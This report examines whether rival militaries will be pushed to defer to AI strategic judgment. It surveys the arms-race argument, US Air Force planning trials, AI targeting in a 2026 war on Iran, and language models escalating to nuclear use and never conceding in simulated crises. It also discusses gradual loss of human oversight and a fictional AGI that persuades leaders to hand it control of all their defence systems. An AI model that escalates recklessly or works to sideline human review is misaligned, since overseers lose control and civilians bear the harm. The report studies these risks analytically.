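# Competitive pressure on rival militaries to defer to AI strategic judgment

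## What it means for a military to defer to an AI strategist

Strategic deference means carrying out an artificial intelligence (AI) system's campaign plans and force allocations without independent human judgment that could change them. It concerns the upper levels of command, where generals and governments decide what a war is for and where their forces should go, rather than the behaviour of any single weapon. Interest in it comes largely from the argument that if one state fought better by letting AI plan its campaigns, its rivals would have to do the same or lose. To judge that argument, one has to know what counts as deference. This is not always obvious, because officers already rely on computers for much of their work, and a human commander will probably still sign the orders even if an AI wrote them.

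### The levels of war

Military writers usually divide war into tactics, operations and strategy. Suppose a small island republic lies 150 kilometres from a larger neighbour that is loading an invasion fleet.

Tactics are how a force fights a single engagement. A captain on the north shore hides a few missile launchers in a quarry, fires on the first landing craft and drives off before the enemy's guns find the spot. Operations link such fights into a campaign by setting which transports the defenders sink first, how many missiles they keep for the second week, and how fuel reaches the north once bombs have closed the southern port. Strategy sets the campaign's aim and what the republic will risk to achieve it. If the aim is to hold the capital for a month until allies arrive, the army should gather round the capital and may have to give up the beaches. If the aim is to make the neighbour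 call off the invasion, the republic should use up its aircraft and missiles early, while the transports are still at sea. Strategy also includes deciding whether to bomb the ports where the fleet is loading, which might end the invasion or turn it into a much larger war.

In practice the levels of war overlap, and armies divide them differently. William Barry, Chase Metcalf and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College describe the American arrangement in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Under joint doctrine, the secretary of defense turns national policy into strategic objectives, and the commanders responsible for each region turn those objectives into campaign plans. The US Army's own doctrine splits the strategic level into national and theatre levels. Strategic judgment means choosing which objectives a campaign serves, what has priority, where forces go and which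 risks to accept. The government and the senior general in the theatre therefore share it.

### Commanders, staffs and loops

Command and control means the people, procedures and communications through which a military directs its forces. Its failure in Iraq in 2003 shows why it matters. American bombing wrecked Iraqi headquarters and radio links, so Iraqi commanders were responding to reports of positions that US troops had already left.

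A 2024 Brookings Institution glossary, which American experts compiled for an unofficial dialogue with Chinese counterparts, treats command as the authority to tell someone what to do and control as the act of telling them. A staff officer or a computer network that passes on the general's orders exercises control on her behalf without holding any authority. Neither term covers deciding what to order, so the island's general could keep all of her authority and send every order over her own network while a machine made the decisions.

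Generals have never done all of that thinking alone. A staff of officers estimates the strength of the enemy fleet, counts the republic's missiles and fuel, and draws up courses of action, each a complete option for achieving a military objective. On the island, one might be to meet the invaders on the beaches, another to hold the armoured brigades inland and counterattack after the landing, and a third to strike the fleet in port. The staff plays each option against the enemy's likely replies and reports the losses and supplies it would involve. The general then picks one, combines two, or sends the staff back to start again. She also wants to know in advance when she will next have to choose. The Brookings experts use the standard American term "decision point" for a time and place at which the commander or staff expects to make a key decision about a course of action. On the island, it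 might come when the fleet crosses a certain line at sea and the reserve has to go either north or south.

Commanders have always depended on other people's judgment, since a staff that presents three options has already rejected a dozen others. Strategic deference to an AI would be new because nobody on the staff or above it would have judged the plan. If a general signs whatever her chief of staff gives her, but the chief of staff has examined the AI's plan closely and would have rewritten a bad one, a person has still judged the plan.

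Two phrases from the debate over weapons come up constantly here. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each decision before anything happens, so the reserve stays put until the general approves the move. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene, so it orders the reserve south and the general may call it back. Both phrases describe a person's place in a procedure, not how much thinking the person does. They also have less official weight than their popularity suggests. Before the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the directive did not require a human in the loop and that the phrase appeared nowhere in the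 department's policy.

### Five steps of reliance

A scale of how much of the work the machine does and how much judgment the humans keep is more useful here than the idea of a human "in the loop."

1. **AI gathers information.** The system combines satellite pictures, radio intercepts and shipping data into an estimate of when the fleet will sail. Officers draw up the options themselves.
2. **AI drafts options.** The system produces several courses of action. The staff checks and alters them, and the general chooses.
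3. **AI recommends one option.** The system ranks the courses of action and argues for the best. The general and her staff examine the case and are able and willing to decide otherwise.
4. **Humans approve its plan by routine.** The plan still goes to the general for signature, but nobody examines it closely enough to change it.
5. **AI issues and revises orders itself.** The system moves brigades and ships as the battle develops. People may watch.

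Strategic deference means routine approval or direct AI command, the last two steps. A military can be on different steps for different activities. The republic might let software reroute supply convoys without human approval while its cabinet alone decides whether to bomb the mainland. It defers strategically only when it gives up independent judgment over objectives, priorities, where to place forces or what risks to accept.

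Barry and his co-authors at the Modern War Institute distinguish centaurs from minotaurs. In a *centaur*, a term they take from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, a human head directs a machine body, and the two together do better than either would alone. In a *minotaur*, the machine is the head. Their everyday example is the Amazon warehouse, where algorithms determine which goods must go to which address and people fetch them. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke describe workers in that position as "the hands of the machine". Barry and his co-authors expect fighting units to move towards the minotaur model because speed is an advantage there, and think this may be appropriate. They resist it at the strategic level, where a minotaur would amount to a "generative AI general officer", arguing that strategy raises moral questions that data alone cannot fully measure.

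The five steps separate what the term "centaur" groups together. This matters because AI influences decisions well before anyone defers to it. If software selects which ships appear on the general's map, it has already shaped her choice. If it drafts all three options, she cannot choose a fourth that nobody thought of. Even so, while AI only drafts or recommends, someone can still notice a bad plan and change it, and the definition of deference depends on that ability.

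Deference also differs from loss of control, which the Brookings Institution glossary defines as a situation in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. A government that defers has deliberately handed over the judgment. It may still be able to switch the system off and, if it still has human planners, return the work to them.

### What a signature proves

Officers can go from examining an AI's recommendations to approving them unexamined without any new regulation or software. The same general signs the plan either way, so an outsider reading the procedure would still see a human in the loop.

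Israel's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza shows how little a required human approval may involve. According to the War College account, the system estimated how likely each person was to belong to a terrorist group and sent cases that reached 90 percent to a human analyst. Analysts reviewed every one of these cases, but they spent an average of twenty seconds on each and often checked only that the target was a man. Because Lavender identified individuals rather than planning campaigns, its use is evidence about human review under pressure, not about AI strategy.

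A signature establishes who answers for the result. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), for example, keeps commanders at every level responsible and accountable for meeting civil-liberties and privacy obligations when their forces use AI. A general can be accountable in this sense for a plan she never read, so her signature doesn't show which step a military is on. To find that out, one would have to ask how long the staff had, whether it held any information that had not come through the system, whether it could have produced another plan in time, and whether anyone has ever sent a plan back without suffering for it. The Brookings glossary sets a similar standard for weapons. Its entry on "meaningful human control" calls for conditions that a signature doesn't show, namely informed and conscious decisions, enough information to be sure that an action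 is lawful, and proper testing and training.

### Two hard cases

Suppose the island's general has accepted all forty plans that the system has given her. She and her staff spent a day on each one, comparing its estimate of the enemy with their own reconnaissance, working out what would happen if the landing came in the south, and looking for gaps. Under the definition, she is not deferring, because her judgment could have changed any of the plans. She accepted them all because they were good. A general who signed all forty unread would have the same acceptance rate, so the acceptance rate is not enough to determine whether a general is deferring. A better test, during an exercise and not a war, is to insert a faulty plan, such as one that leaves the only working port without air defence, and see whether the staff catches it.

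Her independence is less secure than it looks. She will probably study the forty-first plan less closely than the first, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, also makes careful checking less likely. Even a full day's study isn't independent if everything she knows about the enemy fleet comes from the system that wrote the plan. She might also reasonably conclude that a system with such a record knows better than she does, and stop checking. She would then be judging the adviser instead of the plan, much as a patient judges a surgeon. This counts as deference under the definition, whether or not it is wise.

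A general may have full power to object but only ninety seconds to do it before the orders go out. Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox compare this kind of situation to centaur chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. When the player has between thirty and sixty seconds for a move, they note, the "human does not add any value". Chess cannot supply an exact threshold for war, but if anything the comparison understates the general's difficulty. A chess player sees the whole board and has a single move to consider, while she has a fleet and half a dozen brigades to think about and can see only part of the enemy's force. In ninety seconds she can read a summary, which the system also wrote, but she cannot have her staff work out an alternative. With the enemy at sea and no other plan to use, she has little real choice about whether to accept the system's plan, so her approval is routine however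 conscientious she is.

The answer changes if she did her thinking earlier. Suppose she spent a week on the plan, including the two versions that send the reserve north or south, and decided what she would need to see before choosing either. When the fleet turns south, she has ninety seconds to confirm the move, which is enough because the question is narrow and she has already answered most of it. The answer depends on whether she had time to use her judgment at some stage before the order, and whether the situation is still the one she studied. If the system has since rewritten the plan around a landing that nobody foresaw, her earlier study no longer helps her.

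### The difference from autonomous weapons

Much of the public argument about military AI concerns autonomous weapons, which are a separate issue from deference to an AI strategist. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that there is no agreed international definition of these weapons. The US definition depends on the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on the machine's sophistication. Under it, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can pick a target and attack it with no further human action. The definition appears in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive that applies to the development, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Software that sends two brigades to the north shore, and leaves their officers to decide what to shoot at, does not meet the definition.

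A military can use autonomous weapons without deferring to an AI strategist, and vice versa. The republic could defend its beaches with drones that choose their own targets, under a plan that human officers wrote and debated for months. Or it could follow an AI's campaign plan exactly, using crewed ships and ordinary artillery, with a person firing every shot. Imprecise terms obscure this difference. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, complains that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised weapons, and the newer notion of "agentic warfare".

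The official boundary may move, since in June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the new version to cover software as well as drones and munitions. They argue that modern targeting software can combine sensor reports, assign targets and determine when to strike, so the lethal decision lies in the software rather than in the drone or munition. They would define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that "directs the force". That wording would still exclude software that only plans campaigns. Their broader description covers any agent inside the military whose actions can lead to a kill, and it would include a campaign planner because moving a brigade can lead to one.

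The broader definition is too broad for this report. It would count nearly all planning software as a weapon and obscure a distinct kind of failure, in which a state loses a war because of a bad plan even though every shot was lawful and well aimed. But Bondar and Mande are right that the same software can shape both kinds of decision. A system that nominates thousands of targets also determines, in effect, where a force directs its effort. Barry and his co-authors suspect that something like this happened in Gaza. They think Lavender made the strikes more lethal, while calculations about how to end the war and what peace might follow were probably missing.

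## The argument that rivals must follow or lose

People who expect militaries to defer to AI strategists mostly argue from competition between rivals. Some are urging their own armed forces to prepare, and others are warning of the danger. Several first made the argument about weapons, which affects how well it applies to strategy.

### In its proponents' words

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, makes this argument most bluntly. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he predicts that after 2030 AI will entirely control military operations, at least in the decisive early engagements, and that any country that insists on keeping humans in the loop or on the loop "will lose". He bases this on the speed of combat, imagining thousands of drone swarms fighting on land, at sea and in the air while software agents redirect them from second to second. A side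 that slowed down to let people intervene would have its forces "shattered".

Lacey's predictions require AI to advance from today's narrow systems to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means models that match or beat humans at every cognitive task and keep improving themselves. He expects AGI by 2035 even if the most pessimistic forecast he considers is off by a factor of two. But he also writes that if AGI never came, "it would make little difference" to war planners, because the US military has enough recorded exercises and simulations to train something close to an AGI for warfare alone. This makes it unclear how much his predictions depend on AGI. A system trained on exercises might direct drones superbly and still be a poor judge of what a campaign is for, and Lacey gives no evidence that one skill brings the other.

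Lacey also gives people a larger role than "will lose" suggests. Humans would still decide whether to start a war. Beforehand, officers working with AI would write the "commander's intent", a document of perhaps tens of thousands of pages that tells the system what to pursue and what to avoid. This document is the "last order" in his title. Officers who understood it would have exercised their judgment in advance. But in Lacey's scenario the agents may also pull forces out of other regions, or make the strategic judgment to abandon operations in the Taiwan Strait if losses there are too heavy.

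The argument is at least ten years old. In May 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the Terminators turned out to make faster decisions, "even if they're bad". Scharre quotes the full question in a slide presentation, *Ground Robotics*. Work did not conclude that the United States should follow. According to Breaking Defense's *Iron Man, Not Terminator* (2016), he doubted that the best commander would be one "who listens to the machine all the time".

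Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, was less confident. In Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016), he described an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, swung its gun towards the source, then waited for a person to pull the trigger. He said that others would automate that last step and that the United States would have "a fundamental disadvantage" if it did not. He accepted that humans with machines might decide better than machines alone, but didn't know "how long it will be true". A Pentagon spokesman later said Kendall had not proposed any change of policy.

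Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, extends Work's question to a general arms race in speed. In a December 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that when one side makes decisions faster, the other is under pressure to speed up too, even if its officers are uncomfortable with the machines. The race could end in what some Chinese scholars call a "battlefield singularity", the point at which war moves too fast for humans to control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how the race could reinforce itself. Commanders use AI to keep up with large amounts of information, which makes the fighting faster, so they need more AI to keep up.

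In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) imagines wars in which commanders must follow an AI's advice at every turn, or hand it command outright, because the enemy would otherwise gain a decisive advantage. He writes that people in every competitive field would hand over control "because they cannot afford not to". Lacey describes much the same pressure but would respond by educating officers for such a war, while Aguirre wants governments to stop anyone from building AGI.

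### The five premises

None of these writers sets out the argument step by step. Put together, it has five premises:

1. AI will plan campaigns better or faster than human staffs.
2. A military loses that gain if humans keep real judgment over the plans.
3. The gain survives an enemy who adapts to it.
4. The gain is large enough to decide wars between peers, and only imitation offsets it.
5. States see this and cannot trust one another to hold back.

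The conclusion is that all of them give up human strategic judgment, even if all would prefer that none did.

A general who accepted only the first premise could still use the AI as an adviser, as she uses her staff, and judge its plans herself. She would have a reason to stop judging them only if she also accepted the second premise, on which Work and Kendall differed. Work thought that people and machines together would beat machines alone, and Kendall doubted that this would last.

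The third premise is easy to overlook because proponents tend to imagine an enemy who fights the machine directly. Suppose the republic's system always sends the reserve towards the largest landing. A neighbour who noticed could stage a large feint in the north and land in the south. Lacey himself concedes that AGI systems may be brittle and may collapse when they encounter something outside their training data, but he treats this as a reason to keep conventional forces ready, not as an objection to deferring.

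The fourth premise is that the gain is decisive and that nothing short of copying it can be enough. If the republic could blunt its neighbour's better planning by mining the beaches, scattering its missiles or jamming the fleet's communications, it would not need to copy. In Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), Work gives a historical case for imitation. He recalls that many countries had radios and aircraft between the world wars, but only Germany combined them into Blitzkrieg. The others became "fast followers", and by 1944, he said, the Allies were better at it than the Germans. The case also shows that a country can follow years late and still win. Lacey's essay raises a similar difficulty, because the machines' battle may not settle the war. He expects that the loser of the opening battle may refuse to accept defeat, or that both sides may run out of drones and missiles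 first, after which soldiers would have to fight on the ground.

The fifth premise requires states to see the advantage, which may be difficult. Governments can count an enemy's ships and aircraft, but Scharre points out that they cannot easily tell whose algorithm is better without fighting. A race could therefore start from a mistaken belief, because if enough governments accepted the first four premises, they would act on them whether or not they were true. The argument could then correctly predict what states will do even if its advice were wrong. The mistaken belief might even come from an AI. In a fictional scenario in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an American AGI persuades the country's leaders to give it all their defence systems by insisting that only it can stop China's. A government that relied on AI for information about the enemy would have trouble checking such a claim.

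Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a scenario in which military leaders would prefer every country to automate less but do not trust their adversaries to refrain. This is a prisoner's dilemma. To show how it could lead reasonable people to accept terrible risks, they suppose that leaders see a 10 percent chance of human extinction if they automate and a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they don't. The figures are invented, and the choice would look very different if the chance of losing without automation were 55 percent.

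A single state may be enough to start this pressure, and it need not be the strongest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch. If automated campaign planning appeals to such states too, promises between the leading powers would not be enough to remove the fear of falling behind.

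### Faster, better or merely habitual

Proponents often conflate three claims that rest on different premises: that AI is faster, that it plans better, and that people will come to rely on it without ever deciding to defer.

| Premise | The machine is faster | The machine plans better | Reliance grows gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI outperforms human staffs | Needed, for speed | Needed, for quality | Needed only so far as officers come to trust it |
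| 2. Human judgment forfeits the gain | Needed, and true if the decision is urgent | Needed, and hard to show | Not needed |
| 3. The gain survives adaptation | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| 4. The gain decides wars and only imitation offsets it | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| 5. States see this and distrust one another | Needed | Needed | Not needed, though rivalry hastens the process |

If the machine's advantage is speed, human judgment is a handicap because it slows decisions. This is the only version of the argument in which the worse planner can win, which is what Work meant by "even if they're bad". But it applies only to decisions in which minutes matter. Some warships can shoot down incoming missiles automatically because their crews could not react in time, and Scharre expects such machine-run fighting to spread. Strategy usually moves more slowly. Scharre notes that AI does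 not make ships or aircraft much faster, so an exchange of missiles might last several hours and a ground invasion would take days at the very least. At 15 knots, the fleet off the island would need more than five hours to cross the 150 kilometres. Lacey's agents might order forces out of another region in a fraction of a second, but the ships would still need time to arrive.

Even in Scharre's battlefield singularity, people could still control strategy. He thinks something like it might arrive in 30 or 40 years, and compares the people in it to a coach on the sidelines. They could change the machines' general guidance but couldn't intervene in the fighting. They would have lost control of tactics, but their control of strategy would depend on how much their guidance determines and how often they can change it. Scharre expects attackers and defenders in cyberspace to cede control to machines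 much sooner.

Overruling the system can lead to worse results even when a general has plenty of time, such as a week to study a plan that the system wrote in a day. Her judgment affects the outcome only when she disagrees with the system. If she rejects ten plans out of a hundred, and the system was right about eight of them, she has blocked eight good plans to stop two bad ones.

That may still be worthwhile. She should keep her veto if the eight rejections each caused a few days' delay and one of the two bad plans would have lost the capital, or if she can learn to tell the machine's real mistakes from plans that merely look strange. To show that human judgment loses the gain, proponents would therefore have to show that her corrections do more harm than good, weighing errors by their size, and that she couldn't learn to make better ones. Aguirre offers a reason to think she couldn't.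 He argues that a commander in charge of a sufficiently advanced system might see it achieve what she wanted while understanding only a small part of how. But she could still recognize that a plan's aim is wrong without understanding how the plan works. She might follow none of the reasoning behind a bombing schedule and still know that her government does not want the mainland ports bombed.

**Gradual reliance.** Aguirre also describes how a commander could come to defer to an AI system without ever deciding to. The system advises her, its advice repeatedly proves good, and eventually her role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) treats this kind of reliance as a military form of *gradual disempowerment*, an idea from a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that ordinary incentives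 to adopt AI slowly reduce human influence without anyone seizing power. Fujimoto and Benz expect military leaders to replace people with systems that are faster and perhaps cheaper, partly because failing to adopt a superior system "may appear irresponsible". They expect operations then to grow so complex and opaque that human oversight stops being practical.

This version needs the fewest premises. Officers only have to trust the system enough to stop checking it, and a good record in exercises might earn that trust even if the system would fail against an enemy who had studied it. But the conclusion is also weaker, because this version explains how militaries might come to defer without showing that those that refused would lose. A government that noticed the drift could restore proper review, and might lose little by doing so if it still had officers who knew how to plan. The drift may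 be hard to notice, though, since Fujimoto and Benz warn that people could cede authority before anyone detects the loss. They also say that researchers still need a formal framework that defines the process clearly, so for now the mechanism is plausible but has not been measured.

The three can also follow one another. A military might drift into relying on AI because its advice is good, reorganise its forces around the AI's pace, and then find that human review has become too slow. The speed argument would then be true of that military, but only because of its own earlier choices.

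### Flash crashes and flash wars

Scharre compares the arms race in speed mainly to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within milliseconds. Human traders cannot step in at that speed, so a firm that wants to compete has to let its software act. Hendrycks and colleagues recount how trading algorithms reacted to one another in the Flash Crash of 2010, creating a feedback loop that turned ordinary fluctuations into a collapse and erased a trillion dollars of share value in minutes. Like Scharre, they fear a similar "flash war", in which automated forces respond to each other's moves and escalate before anyone can stop them.

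Trading is a weaker example of competition pushing people out than it first appears. The firms handed over the timing and execution of trades, but people could still choose which markets to enter, how much money to risk and when to switch the programs off. Those choices are the closest thing a trading firm has to strategy. The example therefore applies better to drones and cyberattacks than to a general deciding where to place her brigades.

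It is too reassuring as a warning about escalation. The market recovered quickly in 2010, and a country that had lost its air force in ten minutes would not. Exchanges also use *circuit breakers*, rules that halt trading when prices move too violently, and every trader has to obey them because the exchange controls the trading. Two states at war have no such authority above them, and Scharre sees no good way to call a timeout. He still considers circuit breakers vital, according to his interviewer Rodriguez's summary of their conversation. In war, though, the combatants would have to apply them to themselves. An exchange stops everyone at once, so no trader loses by stopping first, but a general who pauses her own systems can't be sure the enemy will do the same.

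## Whether AI plans campaigns better than human staffs

The case for deferring to AI starts from the premise that it will plan campaigns better or faster than human staffs. AI is already much faster at small, well-defined planning problems, and in one US Air Force trial the best tool's plans were also sounder than those of military personnel. There is much less evidence for whole campaigns, because trials of planning software have mostly covered single missions and researchers who ask AI for strategic choices have rarely had a way to tell whether those choices were good.

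### The Nellis experiment

In September 2025 a squadron from Nellis Air Force Base gave software and people the same kind of planning problems at an unclassified site in downtown Las Vegas. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, by the public affairs writer Deb Henley, is the Air Force's own account of the experiment. It was the third experiment that year in the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. Six companies and the squadron's programmers each brought a tool, and American, Canadian and British operators took part.

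The task was to produce courses of action for a battle. The problems included planning an airstrike, finding new bases for aircraft after their own were attacked, and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). For example, a bomber might have several ways to approach its target, each needing different tankers, reconnaissance and attacks on air defences, all arriving at the right time.

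Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, said the tools produced such plans in under a minute, accounting for risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of aircraft. People typically took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the people's plans. Ohlund also put the gain in speed at up to 90 percent, which doesn't quite match the under-a-minute figure, since cutting 19 minutes by 90 percent leaves nearly two minutes.

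Henley does not say who rated the plans, whether the raters knew which ones came from a machine, or how many plans there were. She also gives no scores for the other six tools, so she is comparing the best of seven tools with typical human performance, which favors the software. A commander choosing a product would want the best one, but a claim about AI planning in general also needs the average score across tools.

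Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. He had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and given them an hour to solve problems that spanned air, sea, space and cyberspace. Most knew only air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Their usual networks are classified, so they worked with unclassified stand-ins. The people and the software received the same briefing documents, about 20 pages long, but under pressure the people forgot what they had read. The company behind the 97 percent score had also reformatted the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use, and the one-minute figure excludes those hours of human work.

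The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so the organisers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. Richards and Arrington (2026) add in *The Machine Staff* that the exercise was a two-week sprint, far from fielding a system. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the machine's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her something to build on. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that drawing up courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan.

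Some of these limits strengthen the case for the software. Two weeks is very little time to build a planning tool, and officers in a real war would also be tired and face problems they had never trained for. A better-prepared human team would probably have scored above 48 percent, but the trial cannot show by how much.

The meaning of "viable" matters more. Richards and Arrington say the raters judged whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and available forces. A viable plan can still lose the war. On the island, sending every brigade to the north shore is viable if the roads and fuel allow it, even if the fleet then lands in the south. The rating leaves out how the enemy would respond and whether the objective is worth the likely losses. The Nellis tools did not have to address these questions, which make up much of strategic judgment.

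The other trials in the series support the claim about speed better than the claim about quality. In the summer of 2025, software produced ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while a human staff took 16 minutes to produce three. But an Air Force general said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that some of the software's plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Air University, the Air Force's education command, reported that the software was about as accurate as people in that trial, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the software's share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

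In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools in sequence. The first worked out what could be done about a target, the second ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and the third built a plan around the best match. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and, a week later, could complete five or six in that time with the software. Some of that gain may have come from the week's practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that early trends mirrored the previous successes, but he was referring to speed and the volume of options and gave no new figure for how many plans were viable.

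### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States used AI on a much larger scale in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Its main tool was the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how Maven combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. The user selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

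Language models, until then Anthropic's Claude, let users question all this material in ordinary English. A former Maven technology chief said the models can find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reports that use of the system peaked at roughly 20 billion tokens a day. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write, so the figure measures how much the staffs used the models, not how good the advice was.

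AI was already saving a lot of labour before the war. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as one that drew on more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is strong evidence that AI can do much of a targeting staff's work.

AI's contribution to the campaign plan is harder to determine. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the system can also draft possible courses of action, but the Pentagon declined to give examples from Iran. Nothing officials have said publicly suggests that an AI chose the aims of the war or decided which risks to take.

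Speed also did not correct bad information. On the first day a strike hit a school beside a Revolutionary Guard base and killed at least 175 people, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says data is also the main obstacle to moving AI from targeting into wider planning. It studied the 72-hour cycle in which American staffs plan each day's air missions and concluded that AI could shorten it. But individual units keep much of the necessary data in PowerPoint slides and home-made spreadsheets that planning software cannot access.

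### Why faster targeting did not win the war

The defence analyst John Arquilla argues that this campaign failed strategically despite its use of AI. He first made the case during the war, with *In Iran, air power fails America once again* (2026), and developed it in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*. Air Force generals and Pentagon officials have told him they hope AI will finally make strategic bombing work. He uses the term to mean attacking an enemy's homeland to make its government give in, which has rarely won a war by itself.

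American bombing flattened North Korea's cities, but the war ended in a draw. The United States lost in Vietnam even though its Air Force dropped more tonnage on North Vietnam than fell on Nazi Germany. The apparent successes were partial. In 1999 bombing helped persuade Serbia to leave Kosovo but did little damage to its concealed ground forces. In 2001 the Taliban held out for weeks and fell only after aircraft began supporting local fighters. According to Arquilla, AI let the United States wage another bombing campaign at a higher tempo, but Tehran still did not submit.

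Arquilla credits military AI with gains in drone warfare, maintenance and logistics, and cites a 2019 wargame at Fort Benning in which a small force beat a far larger one after handing its reconnaissance to AI. But he objects to expecting better execution to make up for a bad strategy.

Other accounts of the war support the distinction. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* calls the air campaign tactically impressive, but notes that the war dragged on with the Strait of Hormuz closed and Iran retaliating across the region. An analysis in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that Iran only had to make the United States think victory was not worth what it would take. When bombing failed to reopen the strait, the United States added a naval blockade of Iranian oil exports.

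Targeting means working out how to find and hit things once the objective is set, while strategy requires predicting what the enemy will do after being hit. Faster targeting can have great strategic value. If software lets the island republic sink ten transports a day instead of one, and its neighbour has sixty transports and needs a week to load them, that gain could prevent the invasion. But if the neighbour blockades the island from a distance instead of landing, sinking more transports will not bring in fuel. Iran's hold on the strait posed a similar problem, since a few surviving missiles or drones may be enough to keep merchant ships away.

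The war is therefore evidence against the idea that enough good targeting amounts to a good campaign. It is much weaker evidence about whether an AI would make a good strategist, because people seem to have chosen the strategy. The AI critic Gary Marcus is harsher on AI in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*. He relays a diplomat's view that the United States underestimated Iran's resilience and failed to foresee its countermoves, and that AI was evidently "not good on strategy". But the diplomat only presumed that AI had a part in the strategy. Leaders who ignored good advice from an AI, or never asked for any, could have made the same mistakes. A supporter of deference could blame the failure on human judgment, though there is no evidence that an AI planner would have done better.

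### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested strategic choice more directly by putting language models in charge of imaginary states. Most of these experiments measure how readily the models escalate.

The largest study is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by CSIS and the company Scale AI. It tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios, varying the country being advised and the wording. Each model answered every version five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Baidu's ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use least often, in 8 percent of answers, and GLM, another Chinese model, did so most often, in 23 percent. Nearly all of these answers were threats.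 Google's Gemini chose actual nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

The models were also inconsistent. When asked each escalation question five times, they gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the questions. The researchers left some randomness in the models' output and shuffled the order of the options each time. A military could reduce the randomness, but that would make the answers more repeatable, not necessarily better. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea than when advising any other country. Jensen and colleagues point out that such differences between countries may be strategically appropriate, and their scenarios have no correct answers to check against.

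In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at once. Occasionally the game replaced a move with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

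At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices into it. No model picked one of the eight options for making concessions, however badly it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

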